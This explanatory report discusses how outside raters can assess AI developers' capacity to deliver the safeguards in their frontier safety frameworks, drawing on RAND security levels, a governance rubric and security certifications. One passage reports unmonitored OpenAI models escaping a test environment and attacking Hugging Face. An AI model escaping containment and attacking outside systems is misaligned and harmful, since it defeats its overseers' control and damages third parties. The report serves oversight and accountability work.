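# How outside raters can judge whether an AI developer can deliver promised safeguards

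## What outside raters are asked to judge

An AI safety framework is a developer's policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its advanced AI models. These risks are mostly catastrophic, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and loss of human control over an AI system. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, counted twelve companies with frameworks by December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

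Academics, civil society groups and regulators all have reasons to grade these policies, and some groups publish scorecards, such as the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index and SaferAI's ratings. An outside rater is a person or body that grades a developer without a right to see its internal records. Outside raters can judge the text of a framework fairly well. It is harder for them to judge capacity, which is the competence, staff, money, time and systems the developer needs to do what it has promised. A developer may sincerely intend to follow its framework but lack the people to carry it out.

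### What developers promise, and when it falls due

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, divides a typical framework into four parts. The developer identifies how its models could lead to a catastrophe, gathers evidence on how capable they are, specifies the safety measures each level of capability requires, and arranges for someone to check that staff follow the policy.

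The safety measures, or safeguards, either protect the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or prevent misuse by people who reach the model through the company's products. Weights need protection because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's other safeguards. Measures against misuse include classifiers that screen requests and answers, limits on who gets access, and rewards for outsiders who find a way past the defences. METR found commitments on weight security in eleven of the twelve frameworks and misuse safeguards in all twelve. Nine companies named conditions under which they would halt deployment, and eight named conditions for halting development. The last two figures are out of date because Anthropic, which METR listed under both, dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, as *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund describes.

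Most of the promises require the developer to have stricter safeguards ready if a model passes a capability threshold. OpenAI, for example, has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High needs strong safeguards before release, and a model at Critical needs them even during development. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI judged for the first time that one of its models, Astra, met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The stronger safeguards then became required.

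A developer that writes such a policy therefore commits to protecting models that nobody has built yet. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, it acknowledged that it had defined its early levels of safeguards in detail but deliberately left the later ones largely undefined, because it could not specify the right measures for models several generations away. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) similarly states that the company cannot yet give highly specific detail on what mitigations safety will require.

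Some promised safeguards are research problems. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of developing, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways of talking a model past its safeguards) that would match or beat everyone in its public reward programme combined. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an archive of such goals, the company rated its confidence "moderate" and warned that progress might be hard to predict. In October 2026, nearly three months early, it reported that its automated system had matched or beaten the best human submission in all 24 pairings of eight questions with three generations of classifier. By contrast, in May 2026 Anthropic wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals, that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. A rater in February 2026 would have had little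 basis for telling these two cases apart, beyond the company's own estimate of its chances.

The promises now have some legal force. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework, and New York and the European Union have related rules. In response, OpenAI has written a separate governance framework for California's law and the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic publishes a separate compliance framework. So a rater has to state which document contains the promise, and which version. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. OpenAI changed its terms in April 2025, saying it would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025). It announced another rewrite in August 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026), two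 weeks before it placed Astra at Critical under the old text.

### The Centre for the Governance of AI's rubric

Alaga and colleagues wrote their rubric so that governments, academics and civil society could grade frameworks by the same standards. It has seven criteria and 21 indicators that make them more concrete. Graders give a framework a letter grade on each criterion, from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard").

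| Category | Criterion | What the grader decides |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | Whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the developer followed it |
| | Robustness | Whether it allows for uncertainty and for measures that fail |
| Adherence | Feasibility | How hard the commitments are to meet |
| | Compliance | How likely the company is to comply with them |
| | Empowerment | Whether the staff who implement the framework have the means and the freedom to do so |
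| Assurance | Transparency | Whether outsiders can understand the commitments and the reasons for them |
| | External scrutiny | Whether third parties examine the framework and its implementation |

The paper's sample table of grades covers five hypothetical frameworks. The rubric has no weights, and the paper advises against a single overall grade, since a framework with an F on both credibility and robustness would deserve no praise even with an A on everything else. For anyone who wants a total anyway, the paper offers a formula that gives each of the three categories a weight and multiplies the results. Multiplying does lower the total for a weak category, but the weights don't affect the ranking because they scale every developer's total by the same constant. To count for more, a category would need its weight as an exponent.

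Feasibility is the criterion closest to capacity, and it has three indicators.

Commitment difficulty concerns the promised measure itself. Graders ask whether the necessary science and technology exist yet, whether they will exist by the time the commitment requires them, and whether anyone else has already done what the framework demands. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) separates problems where scientific or technical consensus is missing from problems where consensus exists but organisations fall short in applying it. Only the second kind counts against a particular company, so a poor answer to the graders' questions need not reflect badly on the developer.

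Developer competence is the knowledge, skills and experience of the people who would do the work. The best sign of it is a record of similar projects. Raters should also give credit when a company can fill gaps through partners, training or hiring.

Under "resources committed", raters judge whether the developer has set aside enough time, funding and talent. An unrealistic deadline can make a commitment fail, just as a small budget can. Where a safeguard depends on unusual collaborations or favourable treatment by regulators, the developer also needs social and political capital. A developer's goals can compete for the same people. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic moved a deadline for its experimental security projects from 15 May to 30 September because it had decided to put the relevant resources into a broader round of security improvements. Frameworks rarely include figures that raters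 can use to judge resources. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to a minimum level of staffing or investment for its goals, which would at least give raters something to check.

A feasibility grade combines the difficulty of the promise with the developer's competence and resources, so a company can improve its grade by promising less. Anthropic acknowledged this temptation when it wrote that it could have defined its higher safety levels in ways that made compliance easy but undermined their purpose. Readers therefore learn little from a good feasibility grade unless they also see the credibility grade. Raters can judge capacity better by holding the promise fixed and asking what it would take to deliver it.

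### Cannot, will not, not organised to

The two neighbouring criteria, compliance and empowerment, cover other ways a promise can fail. Under compliance, Alaga and colleagues ask whether it is clear who owns each task, whether staff have incentives to follow the framework, whether the company monitors them, and whether someone separate oversees the work. Under empowerment, they ask whether the people responsible can get the time, money and information they need, and whether they are protected from interference by, for example, the product team. Resources matter for both feasibility and empowerment, since a company can allocate a generous budget (feasibility) that the security team cannot spend without months of approvals (empowerment). Capacity, as distinct from willingness, includes both.

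A single developer may be unable to deliver a safeguard however willing it is, as with the highest level of security for model weights. RAND, a research organisation, grades this protection from SL1 to SL5 by how capable an attacker it can withstand. SL5 should stop top-priority operations by the most capable state institutions. Anthropic quotes RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from the national security community.

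SL4, one level down, would protect against theft by state-level attackers, and the obstacle to reaching it is at least partly a choice. Anthropic used to present this standard as its own future commitment, but since February 2026 it has listed it only among its recommendations for the whole industry. On Williams and Freund's reading, the company will now adopt stronger measures only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer slowed down alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. But it has also written that its higher requirements are very hard to meet unilaterally. The published text would probably look much the same whether the company was unwilling or unable to meet the standard. The rubric's compliance indicators don't help much when leaders rewrite the framework, because they concern whether staff follow it.

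OpenAI is an example of a company that was not organised to deliver safeguards. In the summer of 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI later admitted it had never been monitoring the model that escaped. The company then introduced monitoring that adds about 20% in computing overhead. It did so within weeks, which suggests that it already had the technical means but had not applied them where they were needed. A less charitable reading is that nobody had wanted to add monitoring because of the overhead.

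### The information gap

In all three cases the public learned what was wrong because the company disclosed it. A developer usually knows far more about its own capacity than an outside rater can find out, a difference called the information gap. Part of the gap has a legitimate cause, since the details a rater needs to check a security promise would often help a thief too. Anthropic removes passages from the public version of its Roadmap to protect intellectual property and to avoid telling attackers about its current defences, while its full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (which has oversight of the company) receive the full text.

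*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the frameworks in detail based on what they contain. It acknowledges that its scores reflect whether a commitment is present and cannot show whether it is any good. A developer could earn full marks for promising third-party audits and then hire auditors with too little expertise. According to the paper, evaluators would need internal documents and data on whether the safeguards work to assess quality.

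Alaga and colleagues offer three ways of applying their rubric, mainly because the methods give raters different access to information. In a survey, independent experts, ideally more than twenty, grade each criterion and may give reasons, and the organisers report the averages. A Delphi study adds rounds in which participants see each other's anonymised reasons, discuss them in a workshop and may change their grades. This takes longer and can pull people towards the view of the most prominent expert instead of the best argument. Both methods reduce the noise in individual judgements, but neither adds information that no participant has. If none of the experts has the developer's staffing figures, for example, any grades that depend on staffing will still rest on guesses.

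In an audit, by contrast, graders work under non-disclosure agreements with access to confidential material. They can interview key staff, read financial documents, and visit the offices to run or watch safety tests. The paper identifies credibility, feasibility, compliance and empowerment as the criteria that benefit most from this access. Audits cost more, take longer and depend on the developer's cooperation, so an outside rater usually cannot order one. The rater must instead work from evidence that others have produced and judge how far to trust each piece.

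### Who vouches for the evidence

One way to sort that evidence is by who stands behind it, from the developer's own word to the rater's own observation.

1. A self-report, which no outsider has checked, shows what the developer claims about itself and is prepared to have quoted back at it.
2. A leak or a piece of journalism can show that something happened inside the company that it had not announced, though seldom the whole of it.
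3. A certification shows that an accredited or licensed body found a defined set of systems to meet a published standard over a stated period or at a stated date.
4. An attestation shows that a third party checked one particular claim by the developer and found it to hold.
5. The rater's own test shows how a safeguard that already exists stands up to the attacks the rater tried.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, and had fixed over 18,000 internal security issues. These figures are specific and bear directly on resources, but the company reported them itself, and press coverage (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*) does not make them stronger evidence.

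In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and had spread the work across other teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report and added that OpenAI denied disbanding the team. An outsider can tell from this coverage that the team's status was in dispute, but can't tell much about how many people still do the work.

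The order is based on independence, not relevance. A certificate for a company's office systems may have no bearing on the cluster that stores the weights, while a detailed self-report can address the promised safeguard directly. Even a rater's own test covers only what the developer has already built, and many of the promises concern safeguards it hasn't built yet.

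## Listing what a promised safeguard requires

A rater can't tell whether a certificate or a staffing figure matters without knowing what the developer has to build. The rater therefore starts by restating the promise as an outcome, an attacker or kind of misuse it must withstand, and a date or trigger, and then lists what must exist for the promise to hold.

### Rewriting the promise

Suppose a developer promises to protect the weights of its most capable models from organised criminal groups. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, has published a similar commitment, writing that malicious organisations, including organised crime, should be "highly unlikely" to obtain the weights. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), SaferAI's study of twelve frameworks, gave G42 90% for stating what its weight security must achieve, the highest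 mark on that criterion. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework.

The word "protect" needs replacing because it could mean that no criminal group gets a usable copy of the weights, or only that the company notices a theft quickly, which does little good once the thieves can run the model themselves. The promised outcome also has to cover every place where the weights are. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists five: training, research, internal use, the public service that customers reach over the internet, and installations where another organisation runs the model. A developer could secure its training cluster very well and still have the weights stolen from a customer's data centre.

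A rater needs to define the attacker as carefully as the outcome. Criminals can bribe an employee, blackmail one, or get an accomplice hired, and RAND includes all of these among the ways to steal weights. What the developer must build therefore depends on whether the promise covers insiders. Anthropic's security standard for its third safety level, ASL-3, at first explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In May 2025, the month it activated the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic extended the exclusion to more kinds of insider. After that, a rater working from the March version would have graded a broader promise than the one in force.

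Security triggered only by a model's release comes too late, because thieves can take the weights as soon as training produces them. If the safeguard isn't ready on time, slow security work delays the model when the developer has committed to pause, as Anthropic had before it dropped that commitment. Otherwise, the model exists for a time without the promised protection.

The promise might then be reworded in a longer, clumsier form that a rater can work with: "From the moment training produces a model above the threshold, an organised criminal group is unlikely to obtain a usable copy of the weights from any place where they are stored or run, even if the group has recruited an employee or contractor."

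### RAND's five security levels

RAND's levels let a rater translate "organised criminal groups" into a standard that security specialists recognise. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system should usually stop | Examples of what RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
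| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks | Weights kept only on servers, mandatory outside reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Restricted software interfaces to the weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
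| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The example promise falls at SL3. To build the scale, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways of stealing weights. With the experts' help, it scored how feasible each one was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. It generally assigned the defence against an attack to the lowest level at which the attackers scored above 1. Eight of the 38 attacks were out of reach for criminal groups but feasible for states, so this promise has to cover at most 30.

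Each score covers a single operation, so a developer that many groups attack faces a higher total risk. The scores are also rough averages of expert opinion. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. On SL3, some wanted slightly more security, some wanted slightly less, and others wanted to add or remove a few measures. They disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. One view was that SL3 measures would already stop everyone, and another was that nothing could seriously hinder the most capable states.

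RAND last revised its weights report in June 2024, and only in minor ways. A companion report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026), adapts the five-level scheme to research know-how, which can leak through a short conversation, but it doesn't replace the weights report. The weights report's feasibility scores are now more than two years old, and RAND warned that some could change substantially. An essay from IFP, a think tank, predicts that AI models will increasingly help attackers with few resources. If so, a criminal group in late 2026 may be able to do things that the experts in 2024 thought only states could do. Raters should treat SL3 as the minimum for this promise.

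### Five requirements for protecting weights from criminals

RAND's list for SL3 is long, and an outsider can't check most of it. For the example promise, a rater can group the main items into five requirements. These add to the ordinary security of SL1 and SL2, such as prompt software updates and strong passwords.

#### Limits on who and what can read the weights

Every person and program with access to the weights is a possible route for a thief. RAND recommends that developers keep the weights in a few central, closely managed places, let staff use them only through software that makes copying difficult, and require more than one person's approval for sensitive actions. In the FAR.AI talk *Security*, the speaker said that weights sometimes still sit on researchers' own laptops, but expected companies to cut back on this. An employee's own computer can give attackers a way in. Attackers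 breached LastPass, a password manager, through a media program on an employee's home computer, using a flaw that the program's maker had fixed more than two years earlier.

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, and others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Outsiders almost never learn the number, but they can find out which cloud companies and customers run the model, each of which may hold a copy of the weights. They can also look for public statements about copying controls, though the developer would be reporting on itself.

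#### Round-the-clock detection and response

At any hour, someone has to be able to notice an intruder and stop them from stealing the model weights. RAND expects qualified staff to be available at all times from SL2. At SL3, it also expects automated detection of unusual activity, people who review sensitive use of the weights, frequent searches for signs of a break-in, and decoys that expose intruders.

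A week has 168 hours, so keeping one seat filled around the clock takes 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and illness. Two people on every shift means at least nine. Useful evidence includes job advertisements for night and weekend shifts, and incident reports that state how long a break-in went undiscovered or whether the company or someone else noticed it. Having the tools is weak evidence on its own, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

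#### An insider-threat programme

RAND's description of SL2 leaves out insiders, even though they are one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. At SL3, the developer needs a programme that looks for signs of misuse by employees and contractors, gives colleagues a way to report concerns, and trains staff to recognise approaches from outside. The same controls help against an outsider who has stolen an employee's login, because monitoring can detect unusual activity on the account regardless of who is using it.

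The clearest public evidence about a developer's insider-risk programme is often the promise itself. If a developer excludes insiders from the attackers it plans for, it has no published commitment to run a programme good enough to stop them. Otherwise, a rater can look for insider-risk vacancies, job advertisements that mention background checks, and court cases about former staff who took confidential files. Court cases are hard to interpret because they show both that someone got the files and that the company caught them.

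#### Regular attack testing by outsiders

The developer's own staff tend to share the assumptions of whoever designed the defences. For SL3, RAND recommends an elite external team with substantial funding, access to the system's design and code, and permission to act as an insider. The team should target the model weights and the login systems that guard them.

This is the easiest of the five requirements to observe, provided the developer publishes who tested, when, and what they were allowed to attack. Two tests a year apart are much better evidence of the company's habits than one test before a launch. A public reward programme for bugs on the company's website doesn't meet the requirement, because RAND already expects reward programmes at SL2 and participants rarely get inside access.

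#### Control of suppliers and contractors

An attacker who can't break into the developer may break into a company the developer relies on. The routes RAND lists are services and equipment the developer uses, outside code in its software, and vendors who hold useful information. At SL3, RAND expects suppliers to be about as secure as the developer, and its summary applies this to air conditioners too.

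Companies announce their large cloud and data-centre deals, and many publish lists of the subcontractors that handle customer data. A rater can use these to make a partial list of the suppliers and check which have had breaches. The contracts are normally confidential, so the rater won't see whether they let the developer inspect a supplier or make it fix a fault.

### How long the requirements take to build

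RAND gives no build times for individual measures, saying only that some of the work for the higher levels may take years. The figures here are therefore rough estimates for a large, well-funded developer that already has SL2 in place but has done little work on each requirement.

| Requirement | Estimated time | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on reading the weights | 6 to 18 months | Engineers must rebuild research tools that rely on direct access to the files |
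| Detection and response | 6 to 12 months | Hiring for every shift, and learning what normal activity looks like |
| Insider-threat programme | 9 to 18 months | Employment and privacy law, and the trust of staff |
| Outside attack testing | 3 to 6 months for one test and the repairs | Contracts, access for the testers, and time to fix what they find |
| Control of suppliers | 12 to 24 months | Waiting for contracts to come up for renewal, and replacing equipment |

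Teams can work on most of these at the same time, but a full test has to wait until the rest are in place. Adding one test and its repairs to the slowest item gives about 15 to 30 months. Spending more money shortens some of the work. For example, a company can buy a monitoring service within weeks, although the service will need longer to learn how the developer's researchers normally use the weights.

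Only one dated case is available for comparison. Anthropic introduced its safety levels in September 2023 and, by its own account, activated the ASL-3 safeguards 20 months later, in May 2025. That interval falls inside the range but supports it only weakly, because it covers misuse safeguards as well as security, Anthropic may not have worked on them throughout, and Anthropic had narrowed the promise shortly before activation.

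A rater compares the estimate with the time left before the trigger. If a developer expects to cross the threshold in eight months and shows no sign of having started work on suppliers, it probably can't keep the promise on time unless it delays the model or narrows its list of suppliers. The rater should also count only the work the promise requires. For example, Anthropic's doubts about isolated networks are relevant to SL5 but have little bearing on protection against criminal groups.

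### Rating the list in place of the outcome

Grading a developer by counting the items it has on the list can mislead, because a developer can have nearly all of them and still lose the weights. RAND gives the example of a system with otherwise comprehensive security and a forgotten, less secure copy of the weights somewhere else. Strong defences against hackers don't make up for weak defences against bribery, because a thief needs only one way in. An average across the five requirements hides such weaknesses, so a rater who wants a single figure would do better to start from the one the developer meets least well.

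The opposite mistake is to mark a developer down for departing from the list. RAND says its benchmarks are not a complete standard or a compliance regime, and accepts that a company may reach the same goal by different means. For example, the number of people with accounts matters less if nobody can copy the weights because they never leave a tightly locked device.

In SaferAI's ratings, a company can score much higher for describing its security measures than for saying what they must achieve or giving evidence that they are sufficient. Amazon received the highest score of the twelve companies for describing its measures, 74%, with almost three pages that go down to the encryption standards. It also scored highest for evidence that the measures are good enough for their purpose, but with only 50%, and eight companies got 10% or less. OpenAI received 40% for its measures, which it described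 in detail for models at its High threshold, but only 10% for saying what they must achieve, because it declined to state what level of security would be sufficient.

Nobody can directly observe whether a developer's weights are secure. If there has been no known theft, the developer may be well defended, or no serious group may have tried, or a theft may have gone unnoticed. RAND points out that the most sophisticated intruders usually go undetected for years. The rater therefore needs the list of required measures as evidence of security. For each item, the rater can ask which ways of stealing the weights it would block, and whether any would remain open once all the items are in place.

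### When the promise is too vague to rewrite

Many promises fail at the first step, and those about misuse safeguards do worst. Stelling and colleagues found that no developer scored above 10% on measurable thresholds for these safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Companies did better on security, perhaps because they can borrow established practice from ordinary cybersecurity. These scores cover 2025 versions of the frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the fuller frameworks from five leading developers still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds and clear decision authority.

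A numerical threshold isn't enough by itself either. If each jailbreak attempt has a 1% chance of working and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success. The threshold also needs to specify the attacker's skill, the number of attempts, and what the attacker is asking for.

A rater can make some vague promises specific enough to judge. OpenAI aimed for its misuse safeguards to resist jailbreaks, detect harmful use, and limit access to users it has vetted. Each aim describes an outcome, but the rater must specify the attacker and the required level of success. Meta wrote of reducing risk to "moderate" levels without defining them, which gives a rater almost no basis for making the promise specific.

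A firmly worded commitment can also be too vague for outsiders to check. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), since replaced, the company committed not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures that keep risks below "acceptable levels". An outsider can't tell when the company would have broken that commitment. METR's (2025) example framework has a similar weakness, because development proceeds only when the risk is "deemed acceptable" and the summary doesn't define "acceptable".

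Discretion is a separate problem from vagueness. Most of the twelve companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if it judged a risk material and unjustifiable, so it could leave the system running without breaking its promise. G42, by contrast, firmly committed to "annual external audits to verify compliance with the Framework", so it would break its promise in any year without an audit.

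Both quotations come from 2025 texts. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute listed xAI among the companies with newer frameworks, so a rater should check the wording against the version in force before grading it. Comparing versions can also show how a commitment has changed. Google DeepMind wrote in version 2.0 of its framework that it would update its safety cases, which are written arguments that a model is safe enough, through attack testing and new threat models. In version 3.0, it wrote that the updates "may" happen "if deemed necessary".

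If part of the promise is still unspecified, the rater should look for it in the developer's other current documents, such as a roadmap or a model's safety report. If those don't help, the rater can use a public benchmark and note that the choice was the rater's own. If "strong security" could plausibly mean anything from SL2 to SL4, the rater can grade both ends of the range, and may well find that the developer could easily reach SL2 but has little prospect of reaching SL4. If the promise is too vague to give even a range, the rater should record "no checkable promise", because a low capacity grade would wrongly suggest that the rater had found a shortage of skill or money.

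When a developer says only that it may take a step, a rater can still judge whether it could. For example, xAI can presumably shut down a system that it runs on its own computers. A rater can give credit for that ability and record separately that the company hasn't promised to use it.

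## Reading security certifications

Certifications are usually the first independent evidence outside raters find, because companies list them on their websites. A current certificate can show that the company has some of the ordinary security that the five requirements depend on. It is also modest evidence of capacity, since the company must have had people who could write security controls, run them and satisfy an outside auditor. How much it shows about the protection of model weights depends on its scope, which is often narrower than readers would assume from the logo on the website.

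### SOC 2

In the United States, business customers commonly ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the rules, and a licensed accountant must sign the report. The report is an accountant's opinion, with the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements. Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president interviewed in Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, stressed that SOC 2 is "not a certification". A rater can still read it alongside certificates, because the accountant compares a defined system with a published standard.

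According to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), management of the company being examined describes the system and signs an assertion that the description is accurate and that the controls worked. The accountant gives an opinion on both claims and lists the tests and their results. The company therefore decides what counts as "the system", and the accountant has no duty to look at anything outside it.

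ZenGRC, which sells compliance software, explains that a Type I report covers whether the controls are suitably designed, while a Type II report also covers whether they operated effectively. In a Type I report, the accountant judges the design as of a single date, but a Type II report covers a period, often six to twelve months. Type II is much better evidence of capacity because the company has to keep the controls running after designing them.

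ContractPodAI, which sells contract-management software, has published a Type II report (2025) covering its "AI Based Contract Management Solutions Services System" from 1 October 2023 to 30 September 2024. Someone relying on it in June 2025 would have had no tested evidence about the previous eight months. Companies often cover such a gap with a "bridge letter", in which management states that nothing important has changed since the period ended. The letter is a self-report, even if the company sends it with the accountant's opinion.

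SOC 2 examinations use the criteria in AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020), whose title lists the five categories. A company can choose one or more categories, so two companies that both advertise SOC 2 may have had different examinations. Security and confidentiality matter most for protecting model weights. The accountant assesses whether the controls give reasonable assurance that the company met its commitments to customers and its own system requirements. According to arc42's *SOC 2*, the criteria date from 2017 and their guidance was revised in 2022. They don't refer to any particular class of attacker. A developer could pass without considering whether a criminal syndicate could steal a model, so a rater can't convert a clean SOC 2 report into one of RAND's security levels.

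Outsiders rarely see the report because AICPA's rules restrict it to people who know enough about the system to interpret it, such as current and prospective customers, business partners and some regulators. A company can publish a SOC 3 report, a shorter version for general readers that leaves out the individual tests and their results.

SOC for Cybersecurity, another type of examination by accountants, would suit an outside rater better than SOC 2. Its report is suitable for the general public and by default covers the whole organisation's security programme. It must also include controls that third parties perform for the company, but in a SOC 2 examination management can "carve out" subcontractors, which might include the data centre where the weights are. AICPA's criteria can also apply to a single type of information, so in principle an accountant could examine the protection of model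 weights alone. A developer that wanted to prove its security to outsiders could commission a SOC for Cybersecurity examination, and a rater can reasonably ask why it hasn't.

### ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 27001 is the main international standard for managing information security. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish it jointly, but private certification bodies issue the certificates, and national accreditation bodies check the competence of those certifiers. The standard sets requirements for a management system, which is the routine a company uses to identify its security risks, choose controls, assign responsibility for them and check the results. An auditor first reviews the company's documents and then examines how the company applies them. The certificate normally lasts three years, with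 a shorter audit each year in between.

The 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 has an annex of 93 controls. A company doesn't have to adopt all of them, but it must write a "statement of applicability" that lists the controls it considers necessary, gives its reasons, records whether it has implemented them, and justifies leaving out any control in the annex. An outside rater would learn more from this document than from anything else in the process, but companies rarely publish it. The certificate is easier for a rater to obtain, but it gives the issuing body, the dates and a sentence or two on scope. A scope such as "development and operation of cloud software" may or may not include the machines that train models.

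ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies the same approach to managing AI. A company needs an AI policy, clear responsibilities, a process for assessing AI risks, and assessments of how its AI systems could affect people. It also writes a statement of applicability, this time against 38 controls. The standard is more relevant to whether a developer is organised to manage AI risks than to whether it can prevent theft, so a rater who counts it as security evidence because its title mentions AI will give the developer too much credit.

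### FedRAMP

FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving the cloud services that federal agencies use. It rates services Low, Moderate or High according to how much damage a breach of government data would do. Under the current baselines, a High service needs 410 security controls from a National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue, and a Moderate service needs 323. On the traditional route, an independent assessor tests the service, a federal agency authorises it, and the provider then reports regularly on weaknesses it finds. In 2025 the programme began testing a faster route called 20x, which relies more on automated evidence, so a rater should check which route a service took.

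FedRAMP is the most demanding of these schemes. It is also the easiest to look up, because the government publishes a list of services with their levels. An authorisation applies only within a boundary that the provider draws around the service. If a model runs inside the boundary, the service's login controls, logging and attack testing also cover the copy of its weights there. But the assessor is concerned with the government's data, and copies of the weights outside the boundary get no benefit.

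The authorisation may also belong to another company. In 2025 Anthropic announced that federal agencies could use Claude at the High level through Amazon's and Google's clouds, under authorisations held by Amazon and Google. These are evidence of how well those two companies protect the copies of Claude they host, but they provide little evidence about Anthropic's own staff or systems.

### Do the certificates cover the weights?

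SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001 were common among leading AI developers by 2025. OpenAI listed both and said its SOC 2 report covered its API and the business versions of ChatGPT. Anthropic also listed both and announced an ISO 42001 certificate in January 2025. Google has many certificates for its cloud services, but a rater would have to establish separately whether they cover the systems Google DeepMind uses to train its models. These lists change, so a rater would need to check each certificate against the company's current trust page (the web page where it describes its security) before using it in a rating.

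OpenAI's stated scope is a list of products, as is normal because SOC 2 examinations usually cover systems that provide services to customers. The public service is therefore the most likely of the five places where RAND expects to find weights to be in scope. The training cluster, research systems and internal tools don't serve customers directly, so a company has little commercial reason to pay an accountant to examine them. A developer may have included them anyway, but an outsider can't tell from a product list.

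Even if the audit covers a system that holds a copy of the weights, the auditor may not have tested the controls that protect them. A control that stops staff from browsing customers' conversations may not stop a researcher from copying the model file, though some controls, such as multifactor login, protect both. Without the list of tests, a rater should treat the certificate as evidence of ordinary security on the customer-facing system and mark the training systems as unknown.

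The table shows what each scheme could contribute to the five requirements if its scope did include the systems that hold the weights.

| Requirement | SOC 2 Type II | ISO 27001 | ISO 42001 | FedRAMP Moderate or High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on reading the weights | Tests of general access controls, seldom of copying controls | Access controls, if the company selected them | Very little | Required and tested access controls, but none specific to weights |
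| Round-the-clock detection and response | Tests of monitoring and incident handling, without a set staffing level | Logging, monitoring and incident procedures | Very little | Required monitoring, incident response and regular reporting |
| Insider-threat programme | Often background checks and training | Staff screening and removal of access | Roles and ways to report concerns | Staff screening and training on insider threats |
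| Outside attack testing | Optional | Optional | None | Penetration test by an independent assessor |
| Control of suppliers | Vendor checks, but carve-outs are possible | Supplier controls, if selected | Responsibilities shared with suppliers of AI systems | Supply-chain controls within the boundary |

No scheme in the table fully covers any row at SL3. FedRAMP comes closest on outside testing, but a standard penetration test is still weaker than testing by a well-funded external team with inside access, which RAND recommends. A company with all four certificates would still have to show that it limits copying of the weights, the requirement most specific to AI.

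### The allegations against Delve

A rater also has to consider whether the auditor did the work. This became a public question in 2026 because of Delve, a start-up whose software helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar schemes. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026), a pseudonymous former customer, accused the company of supplying customers with ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place. DeepDelver also claimed that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions and that the audit firms signed them without proper checks. According to an analysis cited in Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports used the same boilerplate, including the same grammatical errors, and every Type II report recorded no incidents and no changes of personnel.

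Delve denies this. It wrote in its *Response to Misleading Claims* that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports. It described the pre-filled minutes as templates that customers must edit, and attributed the similar wording to shared standards. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, its chief executive, Kaushik, later blamed a cyberattack and a smear campaign, but admitted that the company "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He wrote that Delve was removing some audit firms and had halted automation that touched audit workflows. Delve also offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests.

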